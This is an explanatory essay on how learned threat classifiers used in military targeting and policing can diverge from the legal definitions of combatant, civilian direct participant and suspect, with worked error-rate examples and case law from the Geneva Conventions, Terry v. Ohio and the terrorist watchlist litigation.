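# Learned threat categories and the legal definitions of combatant and suspect

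## How can a learned threat category come apart from a legal one?

A threat classifier is a statistical model that scores people by how closely they resemble known militants, threats or criminal suspects. Armies, intelligence services and police forces feed these models fused behavioural data, which combines records of a person's calls, movements, contacts, posts and images into one profile. A high score can put someone on a list for surveillance, questioning or, in war, attack. If the software only proposes names and a person formally decides, lawyers call it a decision support system.

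Under the law of war, an army may attack the enemy's fighting forces, but may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A US police officer needs specific facts about a person before briefly stopping them. These legal tests depend on what someone does, what role they hold, or what an officer knows about them. A classifier instead relies on patterns common among people whom someone has already labeled as militants or suspects. The people it flags may overlap almost entirely or only a little with those who meet the legal test, and nothing in the training procedure ensures that the two groups match.

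### From labelled examples to a list of names

Most classifiers of this sort are built with supervised learning, which *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) defines as training on data where every input comes with the correct output, its label. Here the input is one person's profile and the label is "militant" or "not militant". Software first reduces the profile to features, which are numbers such as how many phone masts a handset connected to in a week or how often its owner changed SIM cards. A training algorithm then searches for a way to combine these numbers that gives labelled militants high scores and everyone else low ones. The trained model can score people who have no label. The organisation picks a threshold, and people who score above it enter the category, after which some action follows.

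Colonel Yoav, head of artificial intelligence at the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, described much the same sequence at a Tel Aviv conference in 2023. He said his staff take "original subgroups" and work out their circle of contacts. They then "calculate relevant features, rank results and determine thresholds", as The Jerusalem Post quoted him, and use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. The starting material was "a list of previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, but neither report explains how a person came to be on that list.

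Human Rights Watch analysed the same presentation and identified the method as positive unlabelled learning. Analysts label some people as militants and leave the rest of the population unlabelled, so the training data need not include anyone confirmed to be a civilian.

### Where the chain can break

A hypothetical man drives for the public works department of an armed group that also governs a town. He carries engineers and pump parts and has never moved weapons or fighters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the law of war as limiting an "organized armed group" to the armed wing, and people with exclusively political or administrative functions remain civilians. On that reading, nobody may target the driver except while he takes a direct part in hostilities. But his phone record looks suspicious. He calls numbers that fighters also call, because officials and fighters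 share a building. He also travels at odd hours and swaps SIM cards whenever a network fails.

Several decisions come between the legal category and an attack on this man. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into stages, from deciding which class of people it is lawful to attack to locating one of them, and argues that a failure at any stage can put a civilian in the line of fire. For a trained model, the steps go from the legal category to an operating definition, then to labels, features, score, threshold and action.

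The operating definition is the description an organisation uses in practice to label data and act on scores. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) states that its written procedure covers persons "identified as members of an organized armed group (like Hamas's military wing)" and those who directly participate in hostilities. This official wording stays close to the law. "Affiliated with the group" would depart from the law, as would "terrorist", which Human Rights Watch points out is not defined in the law of war. If the working definition is "employed by the group", it includes the group's driver before any data is collected. The written definition also does not settle what a data team works with. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study by Passi and Barocas, which found that every translation of an organisation's goals into a technical objective involved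 judgment and negotiation.

Next, someone has to attach the labels, and the easiest source is an existing list. Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), show that analysts searching for couriers took extra training examples from reports containing the word "courier". Suppose the analysts in the driver's town have a captured payroll and label everyone on it "militant". The driver may have joined too late to be on it, but his colleagues are listed, and the model learns from their data to associate a public works driver's weekly routine with militancy.

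Even with perfect labels, a learned category can differ from the legal one because of the features the model uses. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, the facts that themselves make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which only correlate with those facts. His example of a determinative feature is carrying munitions for an armed group. A phone record can show a van's route but not whether the van carried rockets or pump parts.

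The model then combines these proxies into one score. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten proxies in a set has a 90% probability of belonging to the target class, and a person who shows nine has an 80% or 75% probability, depending on which one is missing. Somebody has to check real cases to establish such percentages. Without that check, a score of 80 out of 100 means that the driver ranks fairly high by resemblance to the people on the payroll, not that there is an 80% chance of anything.

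The threshold turns the ranking into a category. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by a group that monitors civilian harm, a man named Christo scores seven out of ten, and the system treats anyone who scores seven or above as a member of the enemy army. If the threshold were eight, the system would have classed him as a civilian. Wolf shows why a commander might prefer a lower threshold. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the people who show every proxy are real targets, but only half of all real targets show every proxy. A threshold that requires every proxy then misses half of the real targets. Lowering it catches more of them but also more civilians, and the driver can be newly classed as a target even though his behaviour hasn't changed.

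Finally, a score that justifies a closer look may fall far short of justifying a strike, yet the same list can serve both purposes. Human review helps only if the reviewer asks the legal question. Christo's analyst has three minutes to go through the evidence. An analyst with the driver's file might spend that time confirming that he made those calls and never find out what he does for a living.

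### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a classifier's outputs with the labels. The one below covers 1,000 invented townspeople, 100 of whom analysts have labelled as militants. The base rate, the share of the population labelled as militants, is therefore 10%.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "militant" | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
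| Labelled "not militant" | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of members that the model finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are not members. It counts the same 45 people but divides by the 125 people flagged instead of the 900 non-members, which gives 36%. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the model sorts correctly, is 93.5%, but a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

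Writers on the subject do not consistently distinguish false discovery rates from false positive rates. Wolf's "rate of false positives" of two in ten is a false discovery rate, because it is a share of the people flagged. The "false alarm rate" in the NSA slides is a share of presumed non-targets, which makes it a false positive rate. Comparing the two numbers directly is misleading because they have different denominators.

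### Model error and definition error

Every figure so far was calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose instead that the labels came from the payroll, and that 60 of the 100 people on it have a continuing combat role while 40 work in the civil administration, like the driver. If none of the other 900 people fights, and the model detects fighters and administrators equally well, its 80 "true positives" are 48 fighters and 32 civilians.

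The table below shows how this model scores against the labels and against the law, and how a flawless model that flags exactly the 100 people on the payroll scores against each.

| | Ordinary model, against labels | Ordinary model, against law | Flawless model, against labels | Flawless model, against law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 8.2% | 0% | 4.3% |
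| False discovery rate | 36% | 61.6% | 0% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 96% |

Model error is disagreement between the model and its labels, while definition error is disagreement between the labels and the legal category. The flawless model has no model error, so the 40 civilians among the 100 people on its list are there because of definition error. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses a similar thought experiment, in which an oracle predicts a proxy label with perfect accuracy. Any remaining gap between the oracle's output and the outcome of interest must come from the label. Definition error can also leave out people who belong in the legal category, as when a payroll omits the neighbour who plants bombs for no wage.

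Ordinary accuracy figures cannot reveal definition error because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, as Colijn and Podar describe, then train the model on one part and test it on the other. Here the payroll supplied the labels for both parts, so when the model flags one of the driver's colleagues in the test part, the tester finds the label "militant" and records a success. More data and a better algorithm will reduce model error, and random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out as the dataset grows. But more data will not correct a systematic rule such as "everyone on the payroll", and a better model reproduces it more faithfully.

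The same thing happens in policing. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers train models on arrests, and the models predict who may be arrested instead of who may commit a crime, as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains. Fogliato and colleagues, cited in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), question whether arrest can serve as a proxy for offending at all, since its validity differs by race. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the general problem "proxy-construct mismatch" and gives a hospital example, in which readmission is a proxy for quality of care. Such labels lack construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure.

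The people who build a model may not notice that its threat category differs from the legal one. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the variable that a model will predict, found that they relied heavily on predictive performance when judging whether they had framed the problem well. That habit favours labels that are easy to predict. Whether someone is on a payroll is probably easier to predict from phone records than whether they have a combat role, because colleagues call one another whatever their jobs.

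### What kind of evidence exists

Public evidence about real systems varies widely in quality. The NSA slides are a leaked internal document from 2012. The IDF's account is an official statement, last updated in October 2026. The best-known account of Lavender, the Israeli system said to rate almost every resident of Gaza, comes from anonymous intelligence sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call (Fortune, 2024). The IDF disputes that account and describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence. Human Rights Watch drew on officials' public statements, press reports, interviews and material that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake, but could not document when or where the tools were in use. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that outsiders cannot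 fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

Academic work is more useful for explaining how a learned threat category can differ from a legal one than for establishing what has happened in practice. Wolf uses the reported Lavender system as an illustration and explicitly does not assume the reports are true. Research on proxy labels draws many of its cases from courts, hospitals and child welfare offices.

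Facts about military systems can also take years to surface. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reported that image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven picked out a vehicle during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. US forces then struck the vehicle, killing two men who, according to a surviving friend, were going home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

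The IDF's statement gives no training labels, thresholds or error rates. The NSA slides give error rates, but the analysts calculated them against their own labels.

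## Whom does the law of war allow to be attacked?

In war, the legal category to compare with a label such as "militant" depends on who is fighting. The treaties define a state's armed forces in some detail but do not define a member of a non-state armed group, although the leaked NSA slides and the accounts of Israeli systems both concern people linked to such groups.

### Wars between states

The definitions start with Article 4 of the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949), the third of the four Geneva Conventions. The article lists the people a captor must treat as prisoners of war. They include members of a state's armed forces, and members of militias and resistance movements that belong to a party to the conflict and meet four conditions: they have a responsible commander, wear a sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly and follow the laws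 of war. They also include inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches.

*Additional Protocol I* (1977) bases its rule about attack on the prisoner-of-war categories in Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention. Under Article 43 of the Protocol, a party's armed forces are all the organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. Their members, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants, who have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who belongs neither to these armed forces nor to any of four groups in Article 4. War correspondents and supply contractors who travel with an army are not in those four groups, so they remain civilians even though a captor must treat them as prisoners of war. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in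 hostilities".

For a regular army, the test is status. An enemy may attack a cook asleep in barracks just as it may attack a rifleman, unless the cook has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Enlistment papers and uniforms show who has this status.

### Why armed groups have no membership rule

Much less treaty law applies when a state fights an armed group. Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share, protects "persons taking no active part in the hostilities" but does not define who belongs to the fighting forces. Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on such wars, uses the terms "civilian" and "organized armed groups" but defines neither. Melzer (2009) recounts in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that a draft article described a civilian as anyone who belonged to neither the armed forces nor an organized armed group, but the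 delegates discarded it in a last-minute effort to simplify the treaty.

Even that draft did not define what makes someone a member. Insurgencies have no equivalent of the national laws that regulate who joins an army. People join by choice, under compulsion or through their clan, and few wear a uniform or carry a membership card. Insurgents also lack the combatant's right to fight, so a state can prosecute them simply for taking up arms. "Combatant" in the strict sense is therefore a status that exists only in international conflicts.

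That leaves two ways to classify a full-time insurgent, either as a civilian who repeatedly takes part in hostilities or as a soldier of the group. Melzer, a legal adviser at the ICRC, rejects the first because one side of the war would then have an army entirely of civilians. His guidance followed five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 experts from governments, armed forces, universities and non-governmental organisations. The experts did not agree on everything, and the ICRC alone took responsibility for the text. It presents the guidance as its own interpretation of existing law, which does not bind any state.

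### Continuous combat function

Only a non-state party's armed wing counts as the "organized armed group". A person belongs to it by holding a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities. Recruits can hold this role before their first attack if the group has trained and equipped them to fight. Someone who completed basic training and then returned to civilian life does not hold it unless the group calls them back.

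An army may attack a person with this role at any time, including at home and unarmed, for as long as the role lasts, so the evidence for the role matters a great deal. Melzer accepts uniforms, distinctive signs and certain weapons as evidence, as well as conduct such as repeated attacks in circumstances that point to a lasting role. He excludes "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse".

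### Direct participation in hostilities

People outside the fighting forces are civilians, and an army may attack them only while they are carrying out a specific hostile act. Under Melzer's guidance, an act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it meets three criteria.

An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. This legal threshold is unrelated to a classifier's threshold. Military harm can be slight and needs no weapon. Passing on a unit's position for an attack is enough, and so is clearing the enemy's mines. Refusing to act as an informer falls short, as does cutting off a town's electricity unless it has a military effect.

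Direct causation means that the harm follows in one causal step, or that the act is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes the harm. A civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, but driving the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not count, although the truck remains a lawful target. Planting a roadside bomb counts, while buying its parts or assembling it in a workshop does not. The experts disagreed about bomb-making, since some thought that building improvised devices could amount to preparing a particular attack.

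An act has a belligerent nexus if it is designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Civilians who block a road to cover an insurgent retreat meet this test, but refugees who clog a road as they flee do not, even though they may delay an army. The test concerns the objective purpose of the act, not anyone's private motives, so even a civilian whom fighters force to take part may lose protection from attack. Exceptions are narrow. For example, a driver who has no idea that his van holds a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection.

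The loss of protection is also temporary. It covers preparation for a specific act and the journeys to and from it, and ends once the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapon and going back to other work. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid counts as preparation even if nobody has picked the target yet, but moving bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not.

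A civilian loses protection from attack each time he fights and regains it each time he stops, which lawyers call the revolving door. Melzer concedes that this makes the opposing army's task harder, but he keeps the rule for civilians who fight sporadically because even repeated participation "does not allow a reliable prediction as to future conduct". An army may not attack such a person on the expectation that he will fight again.

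Israel's High Court took a harder line in a 2006 judgment that Melzer discusses. It accepted the words "for such time" as customary law, which comes from state practice and can bind states that never joined the treaty. But it held that someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them may also be attacked during the rests. The court still required a role in the organisation and actual hostile acts, so a forecast would not satisfy its test either.

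### Applying the tests in one town

Suppose an armed group governs a town and fires rockets from its outskirts. A member of the rocket crew has a continuous combat function even if he only relays the order to fire, because his task is an integral part of the launch, so the opposing army may attack him even between launches. A neighbour who helps once is a civilian, and the army may attack him only from the time he prepares or sets out until he has left the operation.

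The crew's cook is also a civilian. The crew needs food, and he may serve it beside the launcher, but feeding fighters does not harm the enemy in one causal step. He is still at serious risk, because the army may attack the launcher while he is there if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

Melzer treats a recruiter the same way, because recruitment builds the group's general capacity to fight. He reaches a different answer if the recruiter signs up and trains people for a particular planned attack. Some experts at the meetings disagreed with him about recruitment and training.

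The title "police officer" does not determine whether someone may be attacked. An officer who puts down a riot for the town's administration may use force, even deadly force, but keeping order generally lacks a belligerent nexus. If his unit has a standing role in fighting the opposing army, he has a continuous combat function whatever his title. In wars between states, Article 43(3) of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that incorporates an armed police agency into its armed forces to notify the other parties to the conflict.

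A fighter who leaves an armed group regains civilian protection without having to announce it. Lasting physical distance from the group and a return to civilian life can show that he has left, as can a permanent move to an administrative job. A commander who takes off his uniform to visit relatives has not left, and the opposing army may still attack him. During the visit he may look the same as a fighter who has left, since both may be unarmed, in ordinary clothes and at home with their families.

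### The broader US approach

The US *Law of War Manual*, the Department of Defense's legal guide for its own personnel, allows more people to be attacked. It covers anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group engaged in hostilities, on the ground that they share the group's hostile intent. One sign that someone is functionally part of the group is that they do a job for it that soldiers normally do in a state's army. The Manual also lists indirect signs, such as travelling on the group's clandestine routes or entering safe houses that are closed to outsiders. Under the Manual, a person who leaves the group must clearly show the opposing forces that they have left, whereas Melzer requires no declaration.

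Under this approach, the rocket crew's cook and the recruiter may well be lawful targets. The main argument for it is that both sides should be treated equally, so if insurgents may attack an army's cook in his sleep, the army should be allowed to do the same to theirs. Melzer himself argues from parity when he rejects a "revolving door" for full-time fighters, which would let them regain protection between attacks. He writes that this would give them an advantage over soldiers and encourage them to farm by day and fight by night.

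He does not extend the argument to support staff, because he compares them with the private contractors and civilian employees who accompany a state's army and remain civilians. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an insurgent cook is more like an enlisted cook or a contracted one. The parity argument is strong where a group has a disciplined military wing with its own kitchens and clerks, but weaker where a villager feeds whichever fighters come to the door. The risk of error matters more in the villager's case, because the attacking army has no enlistment record to check and a wide definition increases the number of people it could misidentify.

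A developer has to choose between these readings. If the cook is on the model's list, he is a true positive under the US approach and a false positive under the Red Cross one, so the list's false discovery rate depends on which reading is used. The public works driver from the earlier example is not a lawful target under either, because he has no military job.

### Doubt and the duty to verify

An army often does not know which of these descriptions fits a person. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that, in case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is one. These duties fall on people and continue while the attack is under way, so an entry made on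 a target list last month cannot fulfil them.

Melzer applies the rule on doubt both to whether a person belongs to an armed group and to whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation. He requires less certainty than a criminal court would, but as much as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the attacker's own troops or to civilians. The certainty required therefore varies from case to case, while a classifier usually applies one threshold to everyone.

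Some results would fail any version of this standard. In the invented town of 1,000 people, 61.6% of those flagged by the ordinary model were civilians under the law. If an officer knows only that this model flagged a person, that person is more likely than not a civilian.

### The 2023 change to the US manual

For years the US Manual rejected a presumption of civilian status. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts on a law-of-war blog at the West Point military academy, quotes the original 2015 text as stating that, under customary law, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The earlier Manual objected that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. It also warned that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians, in a passage that Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote in Articles of War.

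In February 2023 two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Dick Durbin, asked the department to state the presumption clearly, and it did so on 31 July. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that the person is a lawful target. The department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the law still allows commanders to make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments. The Manual includes a footnote against importing the complex rules of evidence that courts use.

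Several military lawyers objected. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, argued in Articles of War that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that the Manual does not specify how much information overcomes the presumption. He wrote that all the practitioners he had spoken to disliked the change, but did not say how many he had spoken to. Nasu and Watts objected to the word "presume", which the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I had deliberately replaced with "considered" in the rule on persons. In Nasu and Watts's view, the United States had therefore gone further than the treaty's members. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, called the changes significant but confusing to implement.

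The revision also had defenders, whose views Arthur van Coller surveyed for Articles of War. Michael Meier, a retired colonel, welcomed it as correcting a legal mistake. Michael Schmitt thought it matched customary law and how people choose targets in practice. He held that an attacker must positively conclude that the target is lawful, but may attack despite some remaining uncertainty. Van Coller himself would tell soldiers to "treat" a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, because the word describes how to behave while they keep checking. National manuals vary on the point, and the British one requires "substantial" doubt before a person gets the benefit of it.

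Cox would prefer to start from the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which an attacker commits the relevant war crime only if he knows that the target is a civilian. This standard is clearer, but it sets the conditions for convicting someone after an attack, whereas Article 57 governs the care attackers must take beforehand. Cox accepts that an attacker who fails to overcome the presumption might still commit a lesser violation.

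The two camps differ less in practice than their argument over wording suggests. In his second post for Articles of War, Cox reads the new passage as an instruction to consider people civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. A US Army and Marine Corps field manual already gave troops much the same instruction for cases of doubt, though it described this as policy stricter than the law. Cox also calls it "unthinkable" to approve an attack on someone when no information indicates that they are a lawful target. The hard cases are those where an attacker has some evidence, such as a classifier's score, because the Manual gives no figure for how much is enough.

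The quoted wording dates from July 2023. Krass wrote that the department would continue to update the Manual, so anyone relying on the passage should check it against the current edition.

### What a classifier would have to respect

None of these tests depends on whether someone is a "militant", a "terrorist" or an "affiliate". "Militant" could cover both the rocket crew member and the neighbour who helped with one launch last year, although the army may attack the crew member today but not the neighbour. "Affiliate" comes close to the abstract affiliation that Melzer rules out. "Terrorist" may describe a crime, but people lose protection from attack because of their military role, and an army may not attack them as punishment for crimes.

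A model that followed the law would need at least two kinds of label. One would record whether a person has a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding attacks. The other would record whether a person without such a role is currently taking part in a specific hostile act. Both would need dates, because the role label expires when a fighter leaves the group, and the act label may expire within hours, when a civilian hides the weapon and goes back to work.

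Each label would also have to be based on facts about the person being labeled. A person's resemblance to known fighters can give an analyst a reason to look for those facts, but it does not establish what that person does.

The rule on doubt is probably the hardest for a scoring system to follow. The system has very little data on a man with a new phone, no photographs online and few recorded contacts. Article 50 requires an army that cannot resolve its doubt about him to consider him a civilian. An ordinary scoring model has no such default. It gives him a score as it does everyone else, and the score does not show how little information it is based on.

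## When does the law allow a person to be treated as a suspect?

In the United States, the evidence a police officer needs depends on what the officer wants to do. An officer may talk to anyone who is willing, but needs reasonable suspicion to hold a person briefly for questioning and probable cause, a higher standard, to make an arrest. Both standards come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Justia's *Probable Cause* explains that only judges have defined probable cause, since neither the amendment nor the federal statutes in this area define it.

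### From a stop to an arrest

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a police officer may stop a person without probable cause if the officer can "point to specific and articulable facts" which, with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. To pat someone down, the officer must also have reason to believe that the person is armed and dangerous. The case began in 1963, when Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window and peering in. They made about a dozen trips between them and conferred after each one. McFadden suspected that they were planning an armed robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothes and found a revolver on each. The trial judge did not think he had probable cause, but the Supreme Court upheld the search.

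Officers may rely on reasonable inferences they draw from the facts in light of their experience, but not on a "hunch", according to the opinion reprinted in LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*. Justice William Douglas dissented, objecting that the police now had more power than a judge, who could have approved the same search only on probable cause.

The facts must also point to the person being stopped. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Cortez* (1981), officers need "a particularized and objective basis for suspecting the particular person stopped". Border Patrol officers in Arizona had repeatedly found footprints with the same V-shaped sole pattern, and concluded that one guide was leading groups from Mexico to a highway. They used the tracks, the weather and normal walking speed to estimate the night and time he would probably come next. They expected a large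 enclosed vehicle to pass them, collect the group and return about 90 minutes later. Between 15 and 20 vehicles drove past towards the pickup point that night. Two matched the expected type, and the officers saw one of them return on schedule. They stopped it and found a man wearing shoes with the V-shaped sole pattern, and six migrants in the back.

An appeals court had ruled the stop unlawful because the facts allowed too many innocent explanations. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that officers work with probabilities, not "hard certainties".

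Suspicion is not "particularized" if it is based only on where people are or whom they are near. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police could not stop a man mainly because he was in an alley in a neighbourhood known for drugs. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a bar and its bartender, but the Court held that this did not entitle them to search the customers. But in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court allowed police to arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine, because an officer could reasonably infer that they were in business together. Phone network data raises the same problem, because a call to a suspect connects a person to him without showing that they share a criminal enterprise.

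### Can a high score be enough on its own?

Suppose a police model gives a man a score of 94 out of 100, and the officer who receives the alert knows nothing else about him. None of the cases above involved a computed score, so the arguments about whether the officer may stop him rely on analogy to those cases.

*Cortez* offers some support for the stop. The officers stopped a truck because it matched a description they had built from past patterns, though they had not seen anyone in it break the law. In 1989, according to Oxford University Press' *United States v. Sokolow*, the justices ruled 7 to 2 against a traveller whom an airport officer had picked out by the typical characteristics of drug couriers. A model can draw on far more data than an officer can remember, and its developer can measure how often it is wrong. If 60 of every 100 people it flagged turned out to be carrying drugs,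 a judge could hardly dismiss its score as a hunch.

A fixed model also avoids one fault of human profiling, because nobody can adjust its criteria after a stop to fit the traveller. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Sokolow*, pointed out that agents had treated being first off a plane as suspicious in one case and being last off in another.

The main argument against the stop is that a score is a conclusion, while *Terry* requires the facts that support it. If the officer can report only the number 94, a judge has no facts to examine. In a closely parallel case, *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a teenager at a bus stop had a gun. The teenager did have one, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the police had no way to test how the caller knew. Measured accuracy would partly answer this objection, but only if the developer had checked the model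 against actual offending, and police data usually record arrests instead.

Every inference from behaviour, including McFadden's, relies on what other people who behave that way tend to do. This weakens the objection, which critics may raise, that a score describes a group and not a person. McFadden's facts, however, were about what two men had done that afternoon, and they suggested a particular crime. A score based on a man's own calls and journeys is partly about him, but his resemblance to past suspects does not indicate what crime he is committing or about to commit.

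A score alone would therefore probably fail the test, but the facts behind it might pass. If the software shows that the man's phone was at the scenes of three burglaries within minutes of each one, the officer can cite those visits without mentioning the score. If it shows 200 weighted features, such as call times and SIM changes, she can list them, but they do little to suggest a crime.

### The terrorist watchlist

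US agencies also use the term "reasonable suspicion" for their terrorist watchlist, but they apply it differently. Their rules appear in the *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013), a National Counterterrorism Center document that The Intercept obtained. Bennett (2014) described the leak on the legal site Lawfare in *The Intercept on NCTC Guidance for Putting People on Terrorism Watchlists*. In a statement to Democracy Now!, a US news programme, the Center declined to confirm that the document was authentic. However, the basic standard also appears among the undisputed facts in a later court case, so it can be confirmed without the leak.

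Under the Guidance, an agency that nominates someone must have "an objective factual basis" for its suspicion. Guesses or hunches are not enough, but "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary". The definition is also partly circular, since the agency must reasonably determine that a person is "known or suspected" to be involved in terrorism. The American Civil Liberties Union objected in its *Watchlisting Guidance Takeaways* that this lets officials list people who are merely suspected of being suspected terrorists.

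Agencies normally need "particularized derogatory information" to list someone, and a label is not enough. Under the *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance*, a statement that someone supplies false travel documents to al-Qaeda operatives qualifies, but a statement that he "is a supporter" does not. This requirement has large exceptions. An arrest for terrorist activity normally makes someone a "known terrorist", even without a conviction. An agency may also list members of a group without particularized information once its internal process has found that the group engages in terrorism. Their membership replaces the individual conduct that *Terry* requires. The Guidance excludes "neutral associations" such as janitorial, repair or delivery work, so the public works driver in the earlier example might not be listed if the agency knew what his job was.

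Some of the behavioural indicators in the Guidance resemble a classifier's features. They include repeated contact with people who teach violent extremism, and travel to a centre of terrorist activity "for no known lawful or legitimate purpose". Agencies must consider each indicator in context, because it may have an innocent explanation. They may still nominate someone based on a single uncorroborated source they find credible.

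A watchlist entry can also last longer and cover more than a street stop. A stop is brief, and a judge may examine the officer's reasons if the case reaches court. A watchlist entry can rest on past conduct merely "related to" terrorism, and a person acquitted in court may stay on the list. Agencies can also keep separate records for visa and immigration screening on people who do not meet the watchlist standard, including relatives and associates whose involvement is unknown.

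### The case against the watchlist

Twenty-three US citizens who believed they were on the watchlist sued the officials who run it. One of them, Anas Elhady, said he was handcuffed at the Canadian border and held for more than ten hours. In June 2017 the list contained about 1.2 million people, including about 4,600 US citizens or permanent residents. Officials could consider a person's travel, associates, financial transactions and study of Arabic. They could also consider race or religion, but not as the only grounds.

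In *Elhady v. Kable* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that the procedure for challenging a listing violated the right to due process. Judge Anthony Trenga found the standard for inclusion vague and repeated his earlier warning that "completely innocent conduct" could lead to a listing through a chain of speculative inferences. He called the redress system a "black box" because people who complained never learned whether they were on the list or why.

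In 2021, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit unanimously reversed the decision in *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV*. They reasoned that airport delays and border inspections did not deprive the plaintiffs of any constitutionally protected liberty, so the government owed them no additional procedure. They also accepted the government's reasons for secrecy, including that a terrorist group could send members through an airport if it knew they were not on the list. People could still bring narrower challenges to particular uses of the list. *Elhady Reversed*, a law review essay, criticises this kind of deference to national security claims for understating the harm to plaintiffs and the risk of error.

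The reversal settled what procedure the government owes, but not how accurate the list is. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, the screening centre receives about 113,000 nominations a year and accepts around 99% of them. That rate could mean that agencies send only well-supported names or that the centre approves weak ones. Complaints add little evidence. About 15,000 people complete a redress inquiry each year, but 98% have no connection to anyone on the list, which leaves roughly 300 who do.

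### European rules on police data

Article 6 of Directive 2016/680, the European Union's data protection law for police and criminal courts, requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between classes of people in the data they hold. One class is for people if there are serious grounds to believe they have committed, or are about to commit, a crime. Convicted people, victims, witnesses and suspects' contacts belong in other classes. A police force that relabels people as suspects only because they often phone a suspect therefore blurs a distinction that the directive requires it to keep.

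Article 7 requires authorities to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. A classifier's score does not fit neatly into either category, because no person made the assessment and the score is not a fact in the way a recorded phone call is. If a database stores "high risk" beside a man's address, a later reader may take both as established. The directive does not apply to national security work outside the scope of EU law, which limits its effect on intelligence services.

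### Passenger records and self-learning systems

The EU also requires airlines to send national passenger information units the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the Union. Each unit compares the data with police databases and with pre-determined criteria designed to find people whom nobody yet suspects. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the scheme but read the directive behind it narrowly.

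The judges ruled that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that the judges derived this limit from the word "pre-determined". They also reasoned, in the full judgment, that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, officials cannot check the result properly and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court.

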